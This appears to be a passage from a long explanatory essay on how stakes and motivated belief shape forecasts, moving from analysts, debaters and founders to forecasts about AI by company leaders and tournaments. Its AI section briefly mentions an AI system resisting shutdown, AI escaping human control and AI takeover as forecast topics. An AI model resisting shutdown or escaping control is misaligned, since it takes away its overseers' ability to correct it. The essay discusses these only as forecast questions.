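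The study is therefore good evidence that these managers were sincere, but weaker evidence that their beliefs were motivated. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who used all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. That could explain why the managers missed it, but not why they bought more than the analysts.

Differences among the managers suggest that motive may have affected their beliefs. Trading cost managers at issuing firms 6.0 points more than managers at investing firms. It also cost managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis 6.7 points more than managers at the firms that held up best. This pattern fits the contagious denial in Bénabou's groupthink model. But the managers weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, and those who believed most in housing may have gone to work for the firms that depended on it most. Cheng and colleagues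 suggest that such firms may prefer optimists because they cost less to motivate.

After the crisis, policymakers wanted lenders to keep more "skin in the game". The managers had a large stake in housing through their own homes, and it didn't make them cautious. A rule forcing them to hold more of what they sold might have deterred people who knew the loans were bad, but sincere optimists would have accepted it willingly.

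### Analysts who speak in two tongues

Stock analysts with a conflict of interest look much less sincere. An analyst usually publishes both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, compared the two to separate sincere optimists from strategic ones. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. A strategic analyst has reason to recommend buying the shares but keep the earnings forecast low just before the results come out. The company's managers like a "buy" recommendation, which small investors tend to take at face value, but they also want an earnings forecast they can beat.

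Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2002. They called an analyst affiliated if the analyst's bank had recently helped the company sell shares to the public. Among companies that had recently sold shares, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 4.02 on a scale where 5 means "strong buy", compared with 3.87 for other analysts. Yet the affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were on average 7 cents a share lower.

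The split also appeared within the work of individual analysts. The further an affiliated analyst's recommendation was above the consensus, the further the same analyst's earnings forecast for that company tended to be below the consensus forecast. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. Among analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not others, the split appeared only for the affiliated companies. This makes it hard to attribute the split to optimistic people ending up at banks with underwriting business.

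Affiliated analysts kept their positive recommendations about 70 days longer than unaffiliated ones, but they updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed. Someone who followed only the recommendations would have thought affiliated analysts were slow to learn, even though they promptly revised their earnings forecasts, which professional investors read more closely. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes a similar tension between the optimistic advice analysts publish and the useful information they give privately to fund managers.

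The split shows that the analyst is adjusting at least one of the two numbers to suit an audience, but it doesn't show what she really believes, because an earnings forecast is also a public statement. Malmendier and Shanthikumar estimate that 44% to 76% of unaffiliated analysts' advice also shows strategic distortion, depending on the measure. These figures are probably too high, because they include any gap in the expected direction, however small, and random differences between the two numbers would produce many such gaps.

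### Arguing a case until it seems true

Founders and insiders who make a forecast for strategic reasons may end up believing it, because people often come to believe what they argue for. Debaters often do, even when their side is assigned at random.

For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 experienced debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. Teams had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely it was that relevant facts were true, and how likely their side was to win in the other rooms debating the same motion. The second question measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning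 a cash prize.

The two sides had agreed about such facts before the draw. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the proposition rated facts that helped it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters arguing against it did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that the proposition would win in other debates. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow either gap, although the debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. When the researchers asked about the facts again at the end of the preliminary rounds, about 80% of the post-debate gap remained.

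Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no difference to the factual answers. It may have reduced the overconfidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell. Even the larger prize gave debaters little incentive to avoid small biases, because it was paid under a quadratic rule like the one described earlier. If the draw shifts a debater's estimate by half of the 7.2-point gap, she loses only about 6 cents in expected winnings with the €50 prize, which illustrates Brunnermeier and Parker's point about small biases. The competitions' judges, who had no side to argue, answered the same questions more accurately. A debater who matched their accuracy would have earned about €2 more on average with the €50 prize, though the judges may have been more accurate simply because they knew more.

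More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but just as much about the strength of their case. The researchers traced some of the bias to preparation, when debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and then didn't correct for the imbalance. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side also scored higher, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's suggestion that sincere confidence makes people more persuasive.

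The effects were only about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, and debaters hardly changed how they divided money between charities before the debate. But a founder makes the same case to investors and employees for years and, unlike a debater, doesn't have to switch sides. If he began by exaggerating for effect, he could come to believe much of the exaggeration. So a founder who buys more shares in his company today may sincerely believe a forecast he once knew was too high.

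### Money already spent

The founder argues for the product and has also put eight years into it. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Under the related *sunk-cost effect*, people are more likely to continue something once they have spent money, time or effort on it.

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. The students then saw how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Those who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average, while no other group averaged more than about $9.5 million for the chosen division.

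Staw's result has not held up well. Białek and colleagues (2021) repeated his experiment with 365 people and found no escalation; participants invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

Arkes and Blumer reported the best-known evidence on sunk costs in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In a field experiment, they arranged for randomly chosen buyers of a university theatre's season tickets to get an unexpected discount. Buyers who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount, although they all held the same tickets. The difference disappeared in the second half.

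In one hypothetical case, participants were told that an airline company could spend the last $1 million of its research money on a plane that radar can't detect, just as a competitor launched a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 85% of participants said they would finish it. When it had spent nothing, only 17% said they would start it. But the plane was also closer to completion in the first version, so participants may have wanted to finish it regardless of how much had been spent. This problem is common in this research.

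Most of these studies measure behavior, but Arkes and Blumer also asked about belief. People who had already invested in a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who had not invested in it. This fits the earlier suggestion that a sunk investment can raise the value of extra confidence (*S* in the simplified formula).

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined several decades of research in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. Overall, people escalated more when their sunk costs were larger and when they were personally responsible for the original decision. Given the failed replications, it seems reasonable to treat escalation as a real tendency that depends heavily on the situation, and to doubt that any one experiment shows its usual size.

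People may also persist because others admire persistence. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident when they put more into something they had already invested in. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A founder could therefore carry on to protect his reputation, even if he knows the product will probably fail.

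Past rewards can have a similar effect. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* describes an experiment in which people invested in a stock that later only lost money. Only those who had earlier seen an irregular mix of gains and losses kept investing. They had learned that a gain can follow a run of losses, which was true until the stock changed. Anyone developing a new machine learns much the same thing, because setbacks and breakthroughs tend to alternate.

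### When carrying on makes sense

A project can look like escalation of commitment from outside and still be worth finishing. In Delaware Public Media's *Why don't people give up when they're failing?* (2018), the management researcher Dustin Sleesman gave California's planned high-speed railway as an example of such escalation. Whether he was right depends on how much more the railway would cost to finish and what it would be worth once built. Past overspending matters only to the extent that it helps predict those two things. Money already spent can even be a good reason to continue, if it has reduced the remaining cost.

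Persisting can also give a founder new information. Suppose the founder now thinks the product has a 10% chance of working, his shares will be worth $50 million if it does, and finishing it would cost him another $6 million in money and forgone income. If he had to commit the whole sum today, he should quit, because he would be paying $6 million for an expected $5 million.

But suppose he can spend the first $0.5 million on a trial. There is a 20% chance of a good result, which would raise the product's chance of success to 50%. He would then pay the remaining $5.5 million for an expected $25 million, a gain of $19.5 million. A bad result would mean the product can't work, so he would stop. On average, the plan earns him 0.2 × $19.5 million − $0.5 million = $3.4 million.

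He should therefore carry on for now, even though he puts his chance of failure at 90%. Economists call this the value of waiting, or option value, and it depends entirely on his willingness to stop. If he would explain away a bad result and spend the other $5.5 million anyway, he is again paying $6 million for something worth $5 million. A founder prone to escalation therefore has less reason to run one more trial than other founders, though he may be keener to run it.

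Option value can justify the founder's decision to keep working on the product, but it can't justify raising his forecast above 10%. His continued work therefore doesn't show that he believes the product will succeed.

Quitting too early is also a mistake. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester find that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one affect a manager's next decision differently. Outsiders find the second mistake harder to see, because people rarely learn whether an abandoned project would have worked. Collections of famous failures therefore make persistence look worse than it is, while collections of famous founders have the opposite effect.

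### How founders rate their chances

In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. They asked the owners for the odds that their own business would succeed, and the odds for other businesses like it:

| | Own business | Similar businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving odds of 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |

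A third of the owners rated their chances of success at 10 out of 10. Owners who were poorly prepared to run a business were as optimistic as those who were well prepared.

The owners were answering researchers, not investors, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. Some may have treated the question as a test of resolve, and nobody paid them for accuracy. "Success" is also vague, so each owner could define it in a flattering way. Still, the gap between the two columns is hard to justify. Some owners did have better prospects than their rivals, but if the well-prepared owners were no more optimistic than the rest, owners can't have based their optimism much on how prepared they were.

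Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg suggested that people talk up an option once they have chosen it, which would make founders' optimism a result of starting a business. But they surveyed people who had already started, so they couldn't tell how optimistic those people had been beforehand.

### Optimists who become founders

Founders could be more optimistic than the evidence warrants even if founding a company doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people have business ideas, each with a 40% chance of success. They estimate their chances honestly but imperfectly, so half of them arrive at 20% and the other half at 60%. Only people who think they will probably succeed start a company, so there are 500 founders who all estimate 60%, of whom 40% succeed. These founders are overoptimistic even though none of them wanted to believe their idea would succeed. Their only mistake was not considering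 that the people who underestimated their own ideas didn't start companies.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar describe the same process among stock analysts, who tend to cover companies they already like. They compare it to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The person with the most favourable impression should suspect that it is too favourable, but may not.

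Selection can explain why founders start with high forecasts, but not why they would revise them by less than Bayes' rule requires. However, a study that looks only at surviving companies can exaggerate how often founders revise too little. Suppose 100 founders forecast an 80% chance of success, and then their prototypes fail. Half of them lower their forecasts to 36%, as Bayes' rule requires, and close their companies. The other half stay at 80% and continue. A researcher who surveys the remaining founders a year later will find that all of them ignored the failure, although half of the original group revised correctly.

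People can also become overconfident through experience, without any wishful thinking. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) argue that investors judge their own skill by counting the investments they have sold at a profit and at a loss. Since people tend to sell winners and hold on to losers, this count overstates their skill. In one experiment, a computer sold a stock from each participant's portfolio in every round, a rising one for some participants and a falling one for others. Participants whose winners it sold became more confident in their ability than those whose losers it sold, although both groups had picked about 5.8 good stocks on average. An investor who backs start-ups could make the same mistake by counting successful sales but not the weak companies they still hold.

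Random assignment is the best way to separate the effect of a role from the kind of people who choose it. In Schwardmann and colleagues' competitions, being randomly assigned a role moved people's beliefs by several points in 15 minutes, so selection can't fully explain one-sided beliefs. In Hartzmark and colleagues' experiment, people randomly given assets overreacted to both good and bad news and did not become optimistic across the board. If both results carry over to founders, having to promote the company may bias them more than owning it does.

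### Teaching founders to doubt

Researchers can randomly vary how founders handle evidence, even though they can't randomly assign people to found companies. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. The treatment group also learned to state a theory of why their idea should succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The control group used their own judgment to assess their ideas.

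The founders with the scientific training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to drop out in the early stages. In 2024, Camuffo and colleagues published a larger follow-up that pooled four trials with 759 firms. In that study, the training made founders more likely to abandon their idea. Trained founders also tended to change course a few times, rather than never or repeatedly.

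The training didn't change the founders' ownership of their companies or the time they had already spent on them, yet they acted differently on what they learned. So at least part of their earlier persistence came from how they tested their ideas. This doesn't rule out motivated belief, because asking people to imagine the opposite result also removed the bias in the capital punishment experiment that Kunda described.

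The trials measured whether founders quit or changed course, not how likely they thought success was. A trained founder might abandon an idea sooner because he has lowered his forecast, or because he now needs better odds to continue. Most of these companies were also very young. Their founders had months of work to lose rather than eight years, and few had publicly said when their product would be ready.

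## What forecasters of AI have at stake and how their forecasts have moved

Founders and executives make many of the best-known forecasts about artificial intelligence, and they have far more at stake than anyone in the experiments. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune in June, put the value of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at almost $1 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was preparing its own share sale and could be aiming for a similar valuation, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). The researchers and commentators who disagree with these companies also have stakes, but usually smaller ones.

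### Which way each stake pulls

Shares in an AI company are worth more when investors expect AI to become powerful and profitable soon. Company leaders, employees with equity and outside investors therefore have a financial stake in the conclusion that AI will progress rapidly.

It is harder to say what AI companies gain by warning that AI is dangerous. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years, and that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development. 龙 described the reactions in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. Critics thought Anthropic wanted regulation that would hold back its competitors, or was advertising the power of its own models, while supporters thought the warning was sincere. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said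 that an AI lab is a mix of the marketers and lawyers of a trillion-dollar company, researchers trying to build the next model, and people who fear for the future, rather than a single actor. Two forecasts from the same company may therefore come from people with quite different stakes.

Anthropic repeated the warning in its share prospectus. In an amended version from November 2026, the company said it could imminently reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has a legal reason to be accurate there that it doesn't have in an interview. But it also has a legal reason to mention every danger it can think of, because investors can't easily sue over a risk it disclosed.

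Organisations that study the dangers of AI depend on donors who think those dangers are serious. If the risk came to look small or remote, the organisations could lose funding and their staff could lose their jobs. They therefore have a conclusion stake in high risk and, usually, in fast progress. But few people want to be right about a catastrophe, so in the simplified formula a safety researcher's salary and her hopes for her own future push *S* in opposite directions.

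Each new AI ability is bad news for a professor or commentator who has long said that AI is overrated. A tenured professor risks less income than a commentator whose readers pay for scepticism. A founder building a rival kind of AI needs investors to believe that today's leading method will stall, but not that AI in general will. We should expect him to be pessimistic about his competitors' approach and optimistic about his own, so he could be biased in both directions.

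Some people forecast against their apparent interest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize but has publicly argued that transformative AI is decades away. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argued in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that Anthropic was automating its work more slowly than its chief executive claimed. He also put the chance of AI systems taking over the world within ten years at about 20%, so he had no wish to make AI look harmless.

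We learn little from an explanation that fits any forecast, whether it appeals to the forecaster's stake or to motivated belief. These forecasts can be explained by a stake too, since a start-up might want decades of customers and a safety researcher gains credibility by correcting exaggerations.

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists chosen for their exceptional records in scored forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the next few years well hold any particular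 view of distant risks.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians sifting carefully through the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that supports their existing view once "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback" have receded. A superforecaster's reputation depends on her scores, but a forecast for 2100 won't be scored during her career. Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants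 were.

Extreme long-range forecasts don't have to come from bias, though. Someone who expects AI to be fairly harmless until it escapes human control should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. And if participants had already heard most of the arguments, they had little reason to revise their forecasts.

Several of the same researchers tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The worried group were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long supported work on AI risk. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and talking, with a median of 80 hours' work for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end,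 so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Measured in odds, the two groups moved by broadly similar proportions, with the sceptics' median rising by about a fifth and the worried group's falling by a quarter. The sceptics hardly moved in percentage points because they started so low. A person who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled her odds. The worried group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. The movement may not have come from the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

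Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could operate on its own and resist being shut down. Even learning the answer to that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. Both groups would also find a change of mind among their own peers informative. The researchers thought participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but it could also reflect the kind of reputational herding that Scharfstein and Stein described.

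The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. They put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity, a broader category than existential catastrophe, at 30% and 40%. Part of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and how bad the outcome would be. Neither side can expect its forecasts on those questions to be scored for a long time.

### Who was right about AI by 2025

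By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. On AI, events had surprised nearly everybody, and the superforecasters most of all. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
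| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who had less at stake in AI than the experts, were less accurate about it. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results aren't independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of AI models affected all four. The evidence for the experts' view is therefore probably closer in strength to that of a single result than to the odds of about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

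The experts did not do better on every technology. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and here the experts made the larger errors:

| Green technology in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

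In both AI and green technology, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists. They may have had better information, or been more optimistic about their own and their colleagues' work. Their higher expectations made them more accurate in AI and less accurate in green technology. We might conclude that specialists know best if we looked only at the AI results, or that they believe what suits them if we looked only at hydrogen.

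Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups.

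Short-term accuracy was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, so the scores are almost no help in judging who is right about 2100.

One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected that result. Sceptics therefore gain much less credit from being right on such a question than they lose from being wrong.

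The scores group people by expertise, not by employer. A domain expert in AI might be a university professor, an engineer with company shares or a researcher at a charity. These people have different stakes, so we can't tell which stake matters from a difference between them and the superforecasters.

### People who expected fast progress

Epoch AI, with the survey's organisers at AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress through 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If people mostly believe what suits their outlook, this group should have overestimated almost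 everything they were asked to forecast.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
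| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents were nearly right about two benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about SWE-Bench, but they underestimated computer use and hacking, and predicted only about half of the three companies' revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. Revenue was probably running at $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, but even if respondents had started from that figure and tripled it, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

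They also expected far more public concern about technology than there was. This resembles Karger and colleagues' finding that people who worry about AI overestimate how much others worry. The error in the survey is modest, and Epoch AI suspects that many people simply chose a round number such as 2%.

The Cybench error is more relevant to conflicts of interest. Some respondents had reasoned that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this helped lower the forecast. It suspects a similar misjudgment contributed to an error about biological and chemical weapons. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for these weapons to "high" in 2025, and it did. Anyone who discounts an AI company's statements because of its incentives can make the same mistake of giving those incentives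 too much weight.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. Their similar accuracy is not very surprising, because two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil, for example, might expect high scores and still think that most economic work will be hard to automate. If people with short and long timelines give a test result the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one, and neither group should revise its timeline because of that result. A sceptic who doesn't change his view after an impressive benchmark result may be following Bayes' rule, provided that he expected the result and didn't decide only afterwards that it was irrelevant.

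The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then surges. It helped to analyse a survey that tests part of this outlook, so it had a reputational stake in the result. The published answers still include several that didn't favour it, such as the public's lack of concern.

### Amodei on code written by AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made an unusually clear public forecast for someone in that position. On 10 March 2025, at an event transcribed in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, Amodei added, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The table follows the forecast through the next year and a half:

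| Date | What Amodei or Anthropic said about code at the company |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei: "70, 80, 90%" of it is written by Claude |
| October 2025 | Amodei: the 90% forecast is "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then "on many teams", "not uniformly" |
| January 2026 | The company-wide figure is 70–90% |
| May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code |
| September 2026 | Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions |

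The January figure comes from Fortune (2026), the May figure from Anthropic's essay and the September 2026 figure from its prospectus.

In October 2025, a month after the forecast's six months had run out, Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs, based partly on conversations with employees. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The forecast had therefore failed on the usual meaning of its words, but Amodei had said it was true. Greenblatt was more concerned about Amodei's claim than about the original error.

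Amodei correctly predicted that AI would write a much larger share of code, but he expected it too soon. Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025. If the figure had reached 50% by October, Amodei's forecast of 90% was about 40 points too high, but a forecast of no change would have been more than 45 points too low. The company probably crossed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Greenblatt had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which also seems to have been slightly too short.

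Greenblatt suggested reading Amodei's words as a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives the actual outcome, failure, a 35% chance. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and estimated that this gave him "a little over 1 bit" of credit over Amodei. One bit means having given the actual result twice the probability that the other person did. An onlooker who had considered the two equally good forecasters should therefore move to odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of Greenblatt. This revision is small, and it should shrink a little now that Anthropic has reached 90%.

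In October 2025, Amodei seemed to keep both his general idea, that AI would soon write nearly all the code, and the date he had given for it. An honest update would have kept the idea but moved the date back by several months or more. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he forecast that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all software engineering, a period that ends in January 2027. This forecast was more ambitious because engineers don't only write code. They also decide what to build and whether a design is secure, as Amodei had pointed out in March 2025.

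The code forecast was also vague enough for people to judge it in several ways. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune cites a study in Science which found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States, so the forecast looks much worse as a claim about programmers in general, even allowing for the age of the study's data. It looks better as a claim about all useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Greenblatt thought AI's share by that measure was probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025.

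In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced "about as I expected", with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for the three years of general progress he was discussing, but it would excuse almost any result if applied to his code forecast, because it is at least twice the six months he had allowed.

In March 2025 Amodei also made a larger forecast, which nobody can score yet. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and accepted that being wrong might mean "people spend the next ten years laughing at me". Amodei therefore has a reputational stake in being accurate, as well as a stake in conclusions that help Anthropic succeed.

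### Altman on the slow economy

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has admitted errors more openly. At a conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026, he said OpenAI's predictions about technology since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 had been "roughly right", but its views on the social and economic effects had been "pretty wrong". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this".

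Altman went further in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, released on 23 August. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the economy just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

In that remark, Altman was talking about how quickly AI would disrupt existing businesses, not retreating from forecasts of AGI. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that a month earlier Altman had called AGI very close and said that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6, was near the threshold. In August he still maintained that the technological pieces were all in place, and blamed slow adoption mostly on a failure to design the right product.

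Nobody can tell whether Altman revised his forecasts by the right amount, because he gave neither the old number nor a new one. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out that he didn't say how far off the timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts had been wrong. On jobs, he gave no figures in Sydney, and companies including Amazon and HSBC had by then said that AI was replacing some of their workers. TechSpot mentions a survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, which is fast growth, though about half of adults still didn't use them. But in July Altman said that the industry's income had grown more steeply than anyone expected, as the 2025 survey also found. That growth is compatible with the other evidence, since customers can spend heavily on AI without abandoning the companies they already buy from.

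OpenAI had filed confidentially for its share sale in June, and Altman had incentives both to make these statements and to avoid them. If fewer people fear for their jobs, OpenAI may face less public hostility and lighter regulation. Altman also contrasted OpenAI with companies that talk of a "jobs apocalypse", which could help it against competitors. But predicting slower change in the economy is a poor way to appeal to investors who are paying for rapid growth.

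By Altman's account, the news about jobs was also welcome, so his quick response to it is weak evidence of an open mind. A better test would be whether he is as frank about a forecast whose failure would lower OpenAI's value.

Altman's account in July suggests that OpenAI's leaders were not privately certain of enormous demand, though they may have thought a shortfall unlikely. In early 2025 they worried that revenue might not grow fast enough to pay for the computing power they were buying. They expanded into consumer apps and media partly as insurance, so that those businesses could use the spare chips if revenue fell short. Altman said that this sounded absurd in hindsight.

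### Faster than the scenario

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published evidence that should affect almost everyone's forecasts. Its main result was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts this acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and reports that the result led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

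A scenario's title may not match its authors' forecasts. Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario, but Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when the two forecasters, Lifland and Erdil, compared timelines online, according to Epoch AI. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, that will count against the scenario, but only mildly against a forecaster whose median was 2031.

Evidence since the scenario came out has pointed in both directions. Software scores in 2025 were lower than the survey's respondents expected, hacking scores were higher, and METR then found a faster pace at Anthropic. A forecaster who took each result seriously might have moved her date later and then earlier again. Some reversals are normal, though readers may take them for indecision, because a Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict which way the next piece of evidence will move her. By the same reasoning, a forecaster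 who pushes her date back by about a year every year probably started with a date that was too early and isn't correcting enough.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much METR's result should change their views. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. A company could plausibly have that motive whether it was worried about safety or about competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Qiao's urn experiment, a small payment had its largest effect on people who settled on one explanation of ambiguous evidence. Here, the company with the largest stake decides how much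 of the ambiguous evidence others can see and interpret.

Even accurate figures can leave very different impressions. All of these describe how AI has changed work at Anthropic:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | more than 45 times |
| Code merged by the typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
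| Employees' estimates of their own output with the latest model, compared with no AI tools | about 4 times |
| METR's estimate of the pace of AI development, compared with a year earlier | about 2 times |

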